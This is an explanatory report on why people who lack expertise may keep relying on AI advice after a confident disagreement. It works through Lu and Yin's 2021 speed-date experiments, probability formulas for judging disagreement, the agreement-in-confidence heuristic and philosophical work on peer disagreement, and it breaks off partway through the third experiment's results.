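# Over-reliance on AI by users who lack expertise: when confident disagreement does not reduce reliance

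## What over-reliance, confidence and expertise mean here

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, often with no way of finding out that it is. In a self-diagnosis experiment reported in *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people read short descriptions of patients' symptoms in everyday language. For each patient, participants picked the likeliest of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, listened to a recommendation in the voice of an AI symptom checker, and then chose again. Suppose a participant picks a diagnosis, rates it 7, and hears the voice recommend a different one because the symptoms began directly after a large meal. The participant must then keep the first answer or give it up, and is never told which of the two was right.

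Nobody could tell whether a participant who switched in that experiment was over-relying, because the researchers are not medical professionals, no clinician validated the cases, and the analysis did not score any diagnosis as correct. Participants were in no better position to judge. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues point out that laypeople have no training in interpreting symptoms or weighing rival diagnoses, so they have little independent basis for checking a recommendation.

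The one remaining cue is the contradiction between the user's answer and that of the model (the AI system that produces the advice). A user who feels sure of an answer might take a contradiction as a reason to rely on the model less from then on. This report examines the claim that some users do not, which comes from Lu and Yin (2021). *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* found that such contradictions had no detectable effect on later reliance when people had agreed with the model mostly on cases they were unsure about. Lu and Yin inferred that people who feel they lack expertise might not be "sufficiently alarmed" by a confident disagreement and may therefore over-rely. This inference goes further than the finding, and they word it as a possibility.

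### Why users seldom learn who was right

Performance feedback is information on whether a model's answers were correct. It can come case by case or as an overall accuracy figure. Lu and Yin give several reasons why users may have neither. The designers of a model may not disclose how well it performs. Outcomes may take years to arrive, as with models that assist with college admissions, long-term investment or matchmaking. Some outcomes never arrive because the decision prevents them, as when a college rejects an applicant and nobody sees how that applicant would have done there.

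Professionals face the same problem. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) notes that physicians often do not learn whether their diagnoses were correct, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see the results of an investment. Waiting may not help chatbot users. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that people ask chatbots about relationships and careers, where there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

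An overall accuracy figure is useful but limited. A user who knows that a model is right 80% of the time still does not know whether a particular answer is wrong, and the figure may come from cases quite unlike the user's own.

### How experiments measure reliance

Researchers can recreate this situation by choosing questions with known answers and keeping those answers from the participants. The usual procedure comes from psychological research on human advice, where it goes by the name of the judge-advisor system: a "judge" makes the decision, and an "advisor" offers an opinion that the judge is free to ignore. With a model as the advisor, the participant

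1. answers the question alone,
2. rates their confidence in that answer,
3. sees the model's answer,
4. gives a final answer.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, for example, asked people to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants classified a review, answered the question "How confident do you feel in your decision?" on a seven-point scale, saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise both the classification and the rating. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a five-point scale, and in some experiments researchers skip the rating and instead sort the questions beforehand by how confident other people felt about them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found the two-stage design, in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice and can revise their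 answer afterwards, in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

Without a participant's first answer, researchers who see a final answer that matches the model's can't tell whether the model changed the participant's mind or the participant already agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues consider this an ethical issue as well as a technical one, because it matters whether the AI led a competent person into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that researchers can use the first answer to calculate how well an ideal combination of human and AI judgement would have done, and compare actual performance with that.

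The procedure makes people commit to an answer before they see any advice, which many chatbot users never do. A firm prior commitment is one of the conditions that strengthen confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes), so people in these experiments may resist advice more than they would in everyday use.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the model's advice, while trust is an attitude towards the model. The two often go together, but not always. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

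Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. If a question has only two possible answers and the user and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. The user then either follows the model's advice or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| User's first answer | Model's advice | User's final answer | Outcome |
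|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Adopts the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Adopts the advice | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance |

Researchers disagree about how to count cases in which the user and the model gave the same wrong answer from the start. Raees and Papangelis describe a broader convention that counts a user who keeps that answer as over-relying. Schemmer and colleagues count only users who were right at first and then adopted wrong advice. They leave out shared wrong answers because nobody can show that the model influenced the person. The choice matters for low-confidence agreement, in which the model gives the same answer as a user who was unsure. It matters much less for high-confidence disagreement, in which the model contradicts an answer the user felt sure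 of before seeing the advice, because the two conventions then give the same count whenever the question has only two possible answers.

Over-reliance in a single case is also not always a mistake in judgement. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is uncertain and defers to that AI is acting sensibly, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld call the usual definition "outcome-graded" and prefer a "strategy-graded" one, under which reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI only when it can be expected to do better than they would. This seems the fairer standard for judging a person, but it is hard to apply without feedback, because the user then has little basis for that expectation.

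### Agreement fraction and switch fraction

Lu and Yin measure reliance with two numbers. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the user's final answer matches the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopted the model's answer.

Take ten cases. The user and the model start with the same answer in six and with different answers in four. The user keeps the six shared answers and switches to the model's answer in three of the other four. Then

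$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75, \qquad \text{agreement fraction} = \frac{6+3}{10} = 0.9.$$

Most of that 0.9 is overlap. The user would have scored 0.6 without ever looking at the model's answers. The switch fraction removes the overlap, which is why many studies prefer it, but neither number depends on which answers were correct. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model was right in the three cases where the user switched and wrong in the one where the user held firm. Across those four questions, the user went from one right answer to four. If the model was instead wrong in the three cases where the user switched and right in the fourth, the user went from three right answers to none. The switch fraction is 0.75 and the agreement fraction 0.9 in both cases. Without feedback, the user can't tell the two cases apart either.

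Schemmer and colleagues tell them apart by splitting the disagreements according to who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the model's answer, among those where the user was first wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user kept their own answer, among those where the user was first right and the model was wrong. Both equal 1 in the first version of the example and 0 in the second. Under Schemmer and colleagues' narrower definition, the rate of over-reliance is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

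The accuracy of people's final answers alone also doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that accuracy can rise because people have become better at making this distinction, or just because they adopt correct advice more often. Someone who accepts all the advice of a model that is usually right will score well.

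All these measures require a definite decision and a known correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with chatbots often have neither. A user may revise a question several times, use part of a reply and ignore the rest, and later be unable to say which ideas were their own.

### Confidence, calibration and expertise

Confidence is a person's degree of belief that their own answer is correct, and it attaches to one answer at a time. Calibration is how well a person's stated confidence matches how often that person is right, so it only shows over many answers. Someone who claims to be 90% sure of each of twenty answers and gets eighteen right is well calibrated. With twelve right, the same person is overconfident. Calibration is not skill: a person who guesses the results of coin tosses, and says each time that the chance of being right is 50%, is perfectly calibrated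 and has no skill at all. (A 6 on a seven-point scale is not a probability. Experiments with such scales can show whether people are right more often when they feel surer, but not whether they feel as sure as they ought to.)

Expertise needs a similar division between actual skill, which is how well a person does the task, and perceived expertise, which is how competent the person feels at it. People can overrate or underrate their skill. In the Dunning–Kruger effect, for example, people with little skill overrate their own performance. Wolczynski and colleagues, who study personal finance decisions, use the potentially misleading label "experts" for participants who feel expert, but say explicitly that the word implies no credentials.

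Perceived expertise also differs from confidence in a particular answer. A person who claims no medical knowledge may still be certain that a rash is the allergy they have had every spring since childhood. The inference in the 2021 study depends on some people who feel they lack expertise still being sure of particular answers, because someone who never felt sure of an answer could not have a high-confidence disagreement.

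For the same reason, the participants in an experiment on laypeople don't necessarily feel that they lack expertise. Nearly all the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited novices, but a novice at spotting fake hotel reviews may feel quite capable of it. Lu and Yin chose their task, predicting the outcomes of speed dates, partly because it takes no specialised knowledge.

### Resisting advice now and relying less later

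A confident disagreement can lead a user to resist the model's advice in that case and keep their first answer. It can also lead the user to conclude that the model made a mistake and to rely on it less in later cases.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, study human advisers and describe how the later effect could arise without any feedback. Someone who is certain of being right can be equally certain that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, and so has reason to give that adviser less weight in future. Someone less confident has a weaker reason to do so. Confidence is an imperfect substitute for the missing feedback, because how far a disagreement should raise the probability that the adviser is wrong depends on how often the person's confident answers are right.

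Either effect can occur without the other. A participant in the self-diagnosis experiment might keep the first diagnosis, treat the contradiction as an odd case, and follow the symptom checker on the next four patients. Another might change the diagnosis, feel uneasy about it, and ignore the symptom checker from then on.

Experiments measure the two effects differently. For the same-case effect, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* relates participants' confidence before the advice to whether they adopted the AI's answer when it differed from their own. For the later effect, Lu and Yin vary the pattern of agreement and disagreement over a first batch of cases, then observe how much people rely on the model in a second batch, where the model gives everyone the same answers. Their claim is about reliance in that second batch, so an experiment in which confident people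 keep their answers when a model contradicts them does not refute it. Those people may still rely on the model just as much in the next case.

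## Theory: what a confident disagreement should tell a user

When a model and a user disagree on a yes/no question, we can use probability theory to work out which of them is more likely to be wrong. The result depends on how often each is right, not on how sure the user feels.

### A single disagreement

Let $c$ be the probability that the user's answer is right when the user feels confident, and $m$ the probability that the model's answer is right. Assume that the user's and the model's errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the user is right or wrong. The table shows what to expect over 100 confident answers if the model is right 80% of the time.

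| Out of 100 confident answers | User right 90% of the time | User right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 48 |
| User right, model wrong | 18 | 12 |
| User wrong, model right | 8 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |

The two middle rows are the disagreements. The user is right and the model wrong with probability $c(1-m)$, and the user is wrong and the model right with probability $(1-c)m$. Therefore

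$$P(\text{model wrong} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{c(1-m)}{c(1-m) + (1-c)m}.$$

When the user who is right 90% of the time disagrees with the model, the chance that the model is wrong is 18/26, or about 0.69. For the user who is right 60% of the time, it is 12/44, or about 0.27. Both figures are above 0.2, the chance that the model is wrong on a random question, so disagreement gives both users some reason to doubt the model. But the weaker user should still switch to the model's answer, because the model is right in 32 of their 44 disagreements.

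When the two disagree, the model is more likely than the user to be wrong only if $c(1-m) > (1-c)m$, which simplifies to $c > m$. A user who is confident and usually right can therefore still do better by accepting the model's answer. If the user's confident answers are right 85% of the time ($c = 0.85$) and the model is right 95% of the time ($m = 0.95$), the chance that the model is wrong when they disagree is only about 0.23.

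We can also write this result as odds. Before the disagreement, the odds that the model is wrong are $(1-m)/m$. The disagreement multiplies them by $c/(1-c)$, which is 9 for a user who is right 90% of the time, 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time, and 1 for one who is guessing. Users who are guessing therefore learn nothing from the disagreement about whether the model is wrong, however confident they feel.

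Calibration matters here because users know how sure they feel but may not know $c$. Someone who feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time will put the chance that the model is wrong at 0.69 when it is really 0.27. They will keep their own answer in all 44 disagreements and be right in 12 of them, when switching would have made them right in 32. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the source of this under-reliance an "illusion of human competence". An overconfident novice is too alarmed by a disagreement, while a user who is not alarmed enough has made the opposite mistake of treating their own well-founded answer as a weak one. Which mistake novices make more often is an empirical question that can't be answered with algebra alone.

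The value of $m$ should be the model's accuracy on the questions the user feels sure about. These may be easier than average for the model too, so a model that is right 80% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time on them.

### Many cases

A user without performance feedback does not know $m$, but can see how often the model agrees with them. Under the same assumptions, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

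$$\text{agreement rate} = cm + (1-c)(1-m).$$

Calling the agreement rate $A$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{A + c - 1}{2c - 1}.$$

Suppose the model agrees with the user 60% of the time. If the user is right 90% of the time, $m$ is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the model is not much better than a coin toss. If the user is right 60% of the time, $m$ is 0.2/0.2, or 1, and the model is perfect. The same rate of agreement can therefore indicate a weak model or a perfect one, depending on how often the user is right.

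Overconfidence therefore distorts both the user's estimate of the model's accuracy and their judgment of each disagreement. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 90%, and the model is always right. The user sees 60% agreement and concludes that the model is right 62.5% of the time. At the next disagreement, they put both mistaken figures into the single-case formula and get a probability of 0.84 that the model is wrong, when the true probability is zero.

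Agreement and disagreement also tell less accurate users less about a model's accuracy. If one model is 10 percentage points more accurate than another, their agreement rates with a given user differ by $2c-1$ times that amount: 8 points if the user is right 90% of the time, 2 points if the user is right 60% of the time, and nothing if the user is guessing. Chance variation easily hides a difference of 2 points. After twenty cases with 60% agreement, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 11 points. The resulting standard error in the estimate of $m$ is about 14 points for the stronger user and about 55 points for the weaker one, which makes the weaker user's estimate useless. A novice who disregards a few disagreements may therefore be interpreting the evidence correctly.

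A user who rightly lowers their estimate of $m$ need not rely on the model less in every case. Suppose a user is right 90% of the time when sure and 55% of the time when unsure, and has concluded that the model is right 62.5% of the time. The best policy is to overrule the model when sure and follow it when unsure. If the user is unsure about most of the next batch of cases, reliance should stay high. Lu and Yin's finding of no change in later reliance therefore does not by itself show that anyone failed to notice a warning, because appropriate reliance also depends on how accurate the user's own judgment is.

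### Agreement weighted by confidence

People probably use a shortcut instead of solving equations for $m$. Pescetelli and Yeung propose the agreement-in-confidence heuristic, in which a person uses their own confidence in place of feedback. When an adviser agrees, the person treats their own confidence as the probability that the adviser is right. When the adviser disagrees, the person uses one minus their confidence. The person then estimates the adviser's accuracy by averaging these probabilities over all their encounters.

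A contradiction when the person is 95% sure thus adds a score of only 0.05, while an agreement when the person is 55% sure adds 0.55. Someone with two such agreements and one such contradiction would rate the adviser at (0.55 + 0.55 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.38, which is worse than chance. Lu and Yin found no detectable effect of confident disagreement when people had roughly this pattern of experience. If people followed the heuristic closely, a confident disagreement should lower their rating of the model most in this case, because the agreements do so little to offset it.

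The heuristic has its own bias. Its scores match those of the single-case formula when $m$ is 0.5, so it treats every encounter as if the person knew nothing about the adviser beforehand. Suppose a well-calibrated person is 60% sure of their answer and has good grounds to think that the adviser is right 80% of the time. After a disagreement, the adviser's chance of being right is 40% under the heuristic and 73% under the formula. A novice who followed the heuristic with a strong model would distrust the model too much.

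Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea with the judge-advisor procedure and a simple visual task. Two boxes of dots appeared for 160 milliseconds, and participants judged which box held more. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. The advisers were simulated characters, each with a photograph and a recorded voice. In the first experiment, half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half heard no tone.

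Two of the four advisers in that experiment were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time, independently of the participant's own errors. In each pair, one adviser was well calibrated (always right when it claimed to be sure) and the other was not. Under the agreement formula, a participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisers 62% of the time and with the worse ones 54% of the time. That is a small difference to detect, although participants met each adviser about a hundred times.

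Participants as a whole rated the more accurate advisers as more competent, and feedback made no reliable difference to this. The results are weaker for those who got no feedback. Their ratings favoured accurate advisers (p = .07, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if accuracy had no effect) and calibrated advisers (p = .05), but Pescetelli and Yeung count neither result as statistically significant. Both effects did appear in this group on a second measure, how far the advice shifted people's answers and confidence. People therefore seem able to learn something about an adviser without feedback. Whether they learn as much as they would with it is less clear, because groups of 23 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

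### When the user and the model make the same mistakes

Everything so far assumes that people and their advisers make errors independently. But they often share sources of information and habits of thought, so some of their agreement comes from shared mistakes. Users of AI models could face the same problem, for instance when a chatbot repeats a popular misconception that the user already believes.

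In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant 60% of the time. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time, because it repeated most of the participant's mistakes. Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how much the advice swayed them (p = .05), but agreement had a larger one. With feedback, accuracy was the stronger influence on both measures, though agreement still counted somewhat in an adviser's favor.

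A participant who applied the agreement formula to the agreeable adviser, with $c = 0.7$ and $A = 0.8$, would get $m = 1.25$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this result would indicate that the errors are not independent, whereas a feeling that the adviser is usually right would not.

The rule $c > m$ still holds when the user and the model share mistakes. If the user is more accurate overall, cases where only the user is right still outnumber cases where only the model is right. But shared mistakes lead the user to overestimate $m$, and so to rely on the model too much. A novice can therefore over-rely on the model even if disagreement alarms them as it should, because the model seldom contradicts them where they are wrong.

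The third experiment is the most relevant to confident disagreement. Three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but on different cases. When participants were right, the "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with 80% of their high-confidence answers and 60% of their low-confidence ones. The "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and a third adviser agreed with 70% regardless of confidence. If people give agreement more weight when they are confident, those who get no feedback should trust the bias-sharing adviser most and the anti-bias adviser least.

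The first half of this prediction held up fairly well. Without feedback, people rated the bias-sharing adviser highest. Its rating was significantly above that of the adviser whose agreement did not depend on confidence, but only marginally above that of the anti-bias adviser, which contradicted people more when they were sure and agreed more when they were not (p = .07, one-tailed). The second half failed, because people rated the anti-bias adviser slightly above the adviser whose agreement did not depend on confidence. Pescetelli and Yeung call this surprising and warn that the difference was not reliable. Still, this comparison is the closest to the one that matters here, and it provides no evidence that confident disagreement reduces trust in an adviser that also agrees more when people are unsure.

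Follow-up studies from the same Oxford laboratory weaken the case further. Jaquiery (2021), in *Exploring Social Metacognition*, ran two versions of the third experiment without feedback and let participants choose which adviser to hear. In the laboratory version, 24 people chose the bias-sharing adviser 55% of the time, which is not reliably different from half, and the two advisers influenced their answers about equally. In the online version, 50 people chose the bias-sharing adviser 47% of the time, even though the advisers' agreement rates were further apart (90% and 50%, instead of 80% and 60%). Jaquiery does not consider the effect refuted, because it may be too subtle for studies of this size to detect. But the evidence that people learn from agreement is clearly better than the evidence that they weight agreement by confidence.

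People also use advice in the case at hand more crudely than the formula recommends. In another dot-judgement study, *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021) found that participants tended either to ignore advice or to accept it wholesale, and that which they did varied a good deal between individuals. A small, justified increase in suspicion may have no visible effect on someone who uses advice this way.

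### Trust compared with self-confidence

An older account comes from research on industrial automation. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control it manually or use automatic controllers. Their work is associated with the rule that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual control. This rule resembles the comparison of $m$ with $c$, but it compares feelings rather than accuracies.

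The rule describes behaviour quite well. In Lee's (1992) experiments on a simulated plant of this kind, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers (*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*). This does not show that the behaviour was sensible. Lee and Moray report that when disturbances impaired manual control, very few operators switched to automatic control, and operators carried on by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

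The rule predicts that a novice using a strong model will rely on it heavily, and it also suggests why a confident disagreement might not reduce that reliance. Suppose a user rates their trust in a model at 8 out of 10 and their own ability at 3. The model contradicts them on something they were sure of, and their trust drops to 6. They still trust the model more than themselves, so they keep following it. A researcher who recorded only the user's choices would see no effect and might wrongly infer that the user's trust had not fallen. Trust ratings taken before and after the disagreement could reveal the drop, but not whether the continued reliance was a mistake.

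The rule fits the novice's situation imperfectly because self-confidence in the plant experiments means confidence in one's ability to do the job by hand, whereas a high-confidence disagreement concerns one answer. The person who recognises their spring allergy might rate their medical knowledge at 3 and their certainty about the rash at 9. They keep their answer if they compare the 9 with their trust in the model, but give it up if they compare the 3. The rule does not specify which rating people use. If people who feel they lack expertise use the general rating, they could defer to the model even on answers they have good reason to be sure of. This is one possible account of the mechanism that Lu and Yin leave open.

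### Disagreeing about a restaurant bill

Philosophers have asked how disagreement should affect a person's beliefs. In the best-known example, from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), five friends split a restaurant bill with a 20% tip. One works out in her head that each share is $43. Another, who has an equally good record at this, gets $45. Christensen argues that both should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

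Some philosophers resist this. Christensen quotes Richard Foley's view that when another person's opinion conflicts with mine, that person has "by my lights" become unreliable. The agreement-in-confidence heuristic rests on similar reasoning. Christensen replies that the disagreement is also evidence against oneself. If two people have equally reliable watches, and one shows 4:10 and the other 4:20, neither person can conclude that the other's watch is wrong just because it isn't their own. The single-case formula gives the same result. With $c = 0.9$ and $m = 0.8$, a disagreement raises both the chance that the model is wrong, from 0.2 to 0.69, and the chance that the user is wrong, from 0.1 to 0.31.

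If the friend instead announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, the first diner can stay almost as confident as before. She has a check that is much more reliable than mental arithmetic (a share cannot exceed the total) and good reason to think that her friend did not use it. Being very confident that $450 is wrong would not be enough on its own, as another of Christensen's cases shows. A friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and finding out whether it won requires adding three numbers printed on it. You do the sum, find no match, and are at least 99.9999% confident that the ticket lost. Your friend then does the sum and says it won. If you can rule out a joke, your confidence should drop far below that level, because at least one of you has added wrongly and it could as easily be you.

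Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* later stated the underlying principle that, in judging how much another person's opinion should count, one should not rely on the reasoning behind one's own disputed opinion. He warns that without this kind of restriction, a non-expert could dismiss large numbers of experts because the non-expert's own reasoning implies they are wrong. Critics answer with cases of extreme confidence. Suppose the diner has done the sum repeatedly on paper and with a calculator, always getting $43, and her friend claims to have done the same and got $45. Most people feel that the diner can stick to $43, and the critics take this to show that she may use her own result as a reason to discount her friend's. Christensen thinks a different reason justifies her. Two such careful procedures would hardly ever conflict, so something odd has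 happened, and the diner can rule out that she was joking or not making a real effort, but she can't rule this out for her friend.

The $43 and $45 case depends on equal track records, so it does not apply to a novice who disagrees with a stronger adviser. Christensen says that someone with reason to think the other person is better informed, or better at judging the evidence, should change their belief on learning of the disagreement. So a novice should move towards a strong model's answer in most confident disagreements.

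The $450 case does carry over, because checking that a share is smaller than the bill takes no special skill at arithmetic, and a novice may have similar checks in fields they know little about. A patient whose surgeon removed their appendix years ago can reject a symptom checker's diagnosis of appendicitis without any medical training. In the formula, $c$ is close to 1 for that answer, whatever the patient's accuracy on other medical questions. A novice therefore has reason to be alarmed by a disagreement when their confidence rests on such a check, but much less reason when it rests on an impression of what the illness looks like.

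### Three kinds of novice

Over-reliance by people without expertise can look the same in three different situations. For example, a novice might give up their own diagnosis after a symptom checker recommends another.

The novice may have had no confident view, and may have picked a diagnosis only because the experimenter asked for one. If their pick was right and they switch to a wrong recommendation, they have over-relied, but not because they ignored a warning. Disagreement with a near-guess gives them almost no information about the symptom checker. Being more alarmed by it would make them worse off whenever the symptom checker is better than guessing.

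Or the novice may have been confident and wrong. If the symptom checker is right, deferring to it is appropriate reliance, and greater alarm would have led to under-reliance. If there are more than two possible diagnoses, the symptom checker may also be wrong, in which case the novice switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Alarm might have kept them from switching, but their original answer would still have been wrong.

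The remaining novice was confident and right, but gave way anyway. This is the only novice whose lack of alarm caused over-reliance on the case at hand, because taking the contradiction as a sign of the model's error would have preserved the correct answer. People do give up good judgement for bad advice. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults compare the sizes of large crowds and identify similar-looking animals with the help of machine learning recommendations. Participants trusted incorrect recommendations even on tasks that people usually get right, and even when they had information that the system was not confident. But this finding concerns how well people do the tasks, and a person can judge the size of a crowd correctly without feeling sure.

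## The 2021 experiments that produced the finding

The claim that some people react too little to a confident disagreement rests on one experiment, the last of three that Lu and Yin published in May 2021 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. They wanted to know what people base their reliance on when they have little information about a model's performance, and did not set out to study people without expertise. They drew on Pescetelli and Yeung's agreement-in-confidence heuristic and suspected that people check the model against the answers they feel sure of.

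### Sorting speed dates by confidence

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read profiles of real speed dates and predicted whether one person, the dater, wanted to see the other again. Each profile contained 22 pieces of information, including both people's ages, what the dater looked for in a partner, and how attractive the dater had found the other person. Workers made a yes-or-no prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final one. The daters had recorded their wishes at the time, so Lu and Yin knew which predictions were right.

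The researchers wrote the "model's" predictions themselves, which let them choose where it would agree with the workers. To do this, they needed to know in advance how the workers would answer, so they ran a pilot study in which 315 other workers each judged 20 profiles drawn at random from a pool of 214 and rated their confidence in each judgement. This gave about 29 judgements per profile. The quarter of profiles with the highest average confidence (54) became the high-confidence tasks, and the quarter with the lowest (52) became the low-confidence tasks.

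"High-confidence" therefore describes the profile, not the worker judging it. A worker in the main experiments could feel unsure about a profile that the pilot group had found easy. The label also does not mean that people were right, since most of the pilot group gave the same wrong answer on some high-confidence profiles. The researchers used these shared mistakes to keep the model's accuracy constant while they varied how often it agreed with people.

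### Experiment 1: agreement without feedback

In the first experiment, 301 workers judged 30 profiles. The first 20 were high-confidence tasks, on which at least 80% of the pilot group had given the same answer. That majority had been right on 14 and wrong on 6.

One group of workers saw a model that matched the majority on all 20 tasks, so it was right on 14. For the other two groups, Lu and Yin changed the model's predictions in pairs, making one correct prediction wrong and one wrong prediction correct, so that both contradicted the majority.

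| Planned agreement | Agreements | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the model was right | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 | none | 70% |
| 70% | 14 | 6 | 3 | 70% |
| 40% | 8 | 12 | 6 | 70% |

Individual workers did not always side with the majority, so the actual agreement rates averaged 90%, 67% and 45%.

In this design, the rate of agreement does not indicate how accurate the model is. A worker who knew they were right 70% of the time, and who applied the agreement formula to a model that agreed with them 40% of the time, would have estimated the model's accuracy at 25%, when it was actually 70%. The formula fails because it assumes independent errors, and the paired changes violated that assumption.

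The experiment measured reliance on the last ten profiles. These were all low-confidence tasks, chosen because any effect was most likely to show there. The model made the same ten predictions for everyone, seven of them correct, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from what they had seen on the first 20 profiles. Nobody received feedback at any point. Workers earned $1.50, plus $1 if one randomly chosen prediction was correct.

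Workers who had seen more agreement relied on the model more. The three groups differed significantly in both the agreement fraction (p = .027) and the switch fraction (p = .006). In pairwise comparisons, only the groups with the most and the least agreement differed significantly, with small to moderate effects of 0.34 standard deviations on the agreement fraction and 0.49 on the switch fraction.

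Workers who had seen more agreement were more willing to follow the model on the later profiles, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also guessed that it was more accurate, and rated it as more competent, more reliable and easier to understand.

When workers had felt sure about everything they had seen, contradictions reduced their later reliance on the AI. The third experiment seemed to show an exception.

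### Experiment 2: when workers learn the model's accuracy

The second experiment used the same 30 profiles and 466 new workers. This time, after the first 20 profiles, a screen told workers how accurate the model had been on them. Lu and Yin varied the model's accuracy on those 20 profiles and how often it agreed with the majority, setting each at either 50% or 80%, which gave four groups. They expected agreement to matter even after workers had seen the accuracy figure.

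The amount of earlier agreement had no significant main effect on reliance. Workers relied more on the model when they had read that it was 80% accurate than when they had read that it was 50% accurate (p < .001 for both measures). For the switch fraction, the effect of agreement depended on the model's accuracy (interaction p = .029). When the model was 80% accurate, workers who had agreed with it more often seemed to rely on it less, although not significantly so (p = .166). The same workers rated the more agreeable model as more competent and more reliable.

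Lu and Yin suggest an explanation. Workers whom an accurate model has often contradicted may begin to suspect that they are bad at the task, and so lean on the model more. The agreement formula, solved for the user's accuracy $c$ instead of the model's accuracy $m$, shows why this would be reasonable:

$$c = \frac{A + m - 1}{2m - 1}.$$

With $m = 0.8$, an agreement rate of 80% implies that the user is always right, and 50% implies that the user is guessing. The majority answer was right on 70% of the profiles in both groups, but workers could not have known that. They also had other reasons to defer. In the group with an accurate model and little agreement, the model was right in six of the ten planned disagreements.

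The explanation remains a guess. The researchers did not ask workers to estimate their own accuracy until the third experiment, and the pattern may be due to chance. If the explanation is correct, a confident disagreement can push a novice towards the model. For example, someone might read that a symptom checker is right 80% of the time. If it then contradicts them about a familiar rash, they might conclude that they know less about their own allergies than they thought.

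### Experiment 3: sure and unsure

In the first two experiments, people tended to feel sure about every case in the first batch. Most users feel sure about some cases and unsure about others, so the third experiment varied confidence separately for agreements and disagreements. Its 402 workers had not taken part before, and they again received no information about the model's accuracy.

The first batch contained 12 profiles. On ten of them most people had predicted "yes", and the model agreed with this majority on six and disagreed on four. The six agreements were either all high-confidence or all low-confidence tasks. The four disagreements were varied separately in the same way, which made four groups (a 2×2 design). On the other two profiles, the majority and the model both correctly predicted "no". The researchers gave these two to every group to stop workers from adding needless "no"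 answers for variety. Both were high-confidence tasks, so even the groups with "unsure" agreements had two confident ones.

| Six agreements | Four disagreements | High-confidence profiles on which the model agreed | Average number of actual agreements, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Sure | 8 of 12 | 7.46 |
| Sure | Unsure | 8 of 8 | 8.27 |
| Unsure | Sure | 2 of 6 | 6.61 |
| Unsure | Unsure | 2 of 2 | 7.33 |

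In all four groups the model was right on 10 of the 12 profiles (83.3%) and on two of the four disagreements.

The groups had to see different profiles. If everyone had judged the same 12, moving an agreement from a high-confidence profile to a low-confidence one would also have moved a disagreement from low to high confidence, and the experiment could not have separated the effects of the two changes. The drawback is that the groups differed in what they read as well as in how sure they felt about it.

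After the first batch, workers rated the model and estimated its accuracy and their own. They then judged the same ten low-confidence profiles used in the earlier experiments.

Lu and Yin had predicted that workers would rely on the model more if they had been confident when they agreed with it, and less if they had been confident when they disagreed with it. Neither prediction held in every case. The two factors interacted (p = .027 for the agreement fraction, p = .006 for the switch fraction).

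- Among workers whose agreements had mostly been confident, those with confident disagreements relied on the model less than those with unsure ones (p = .005 for the agreement fraction, p = .002 for the switch fraction).
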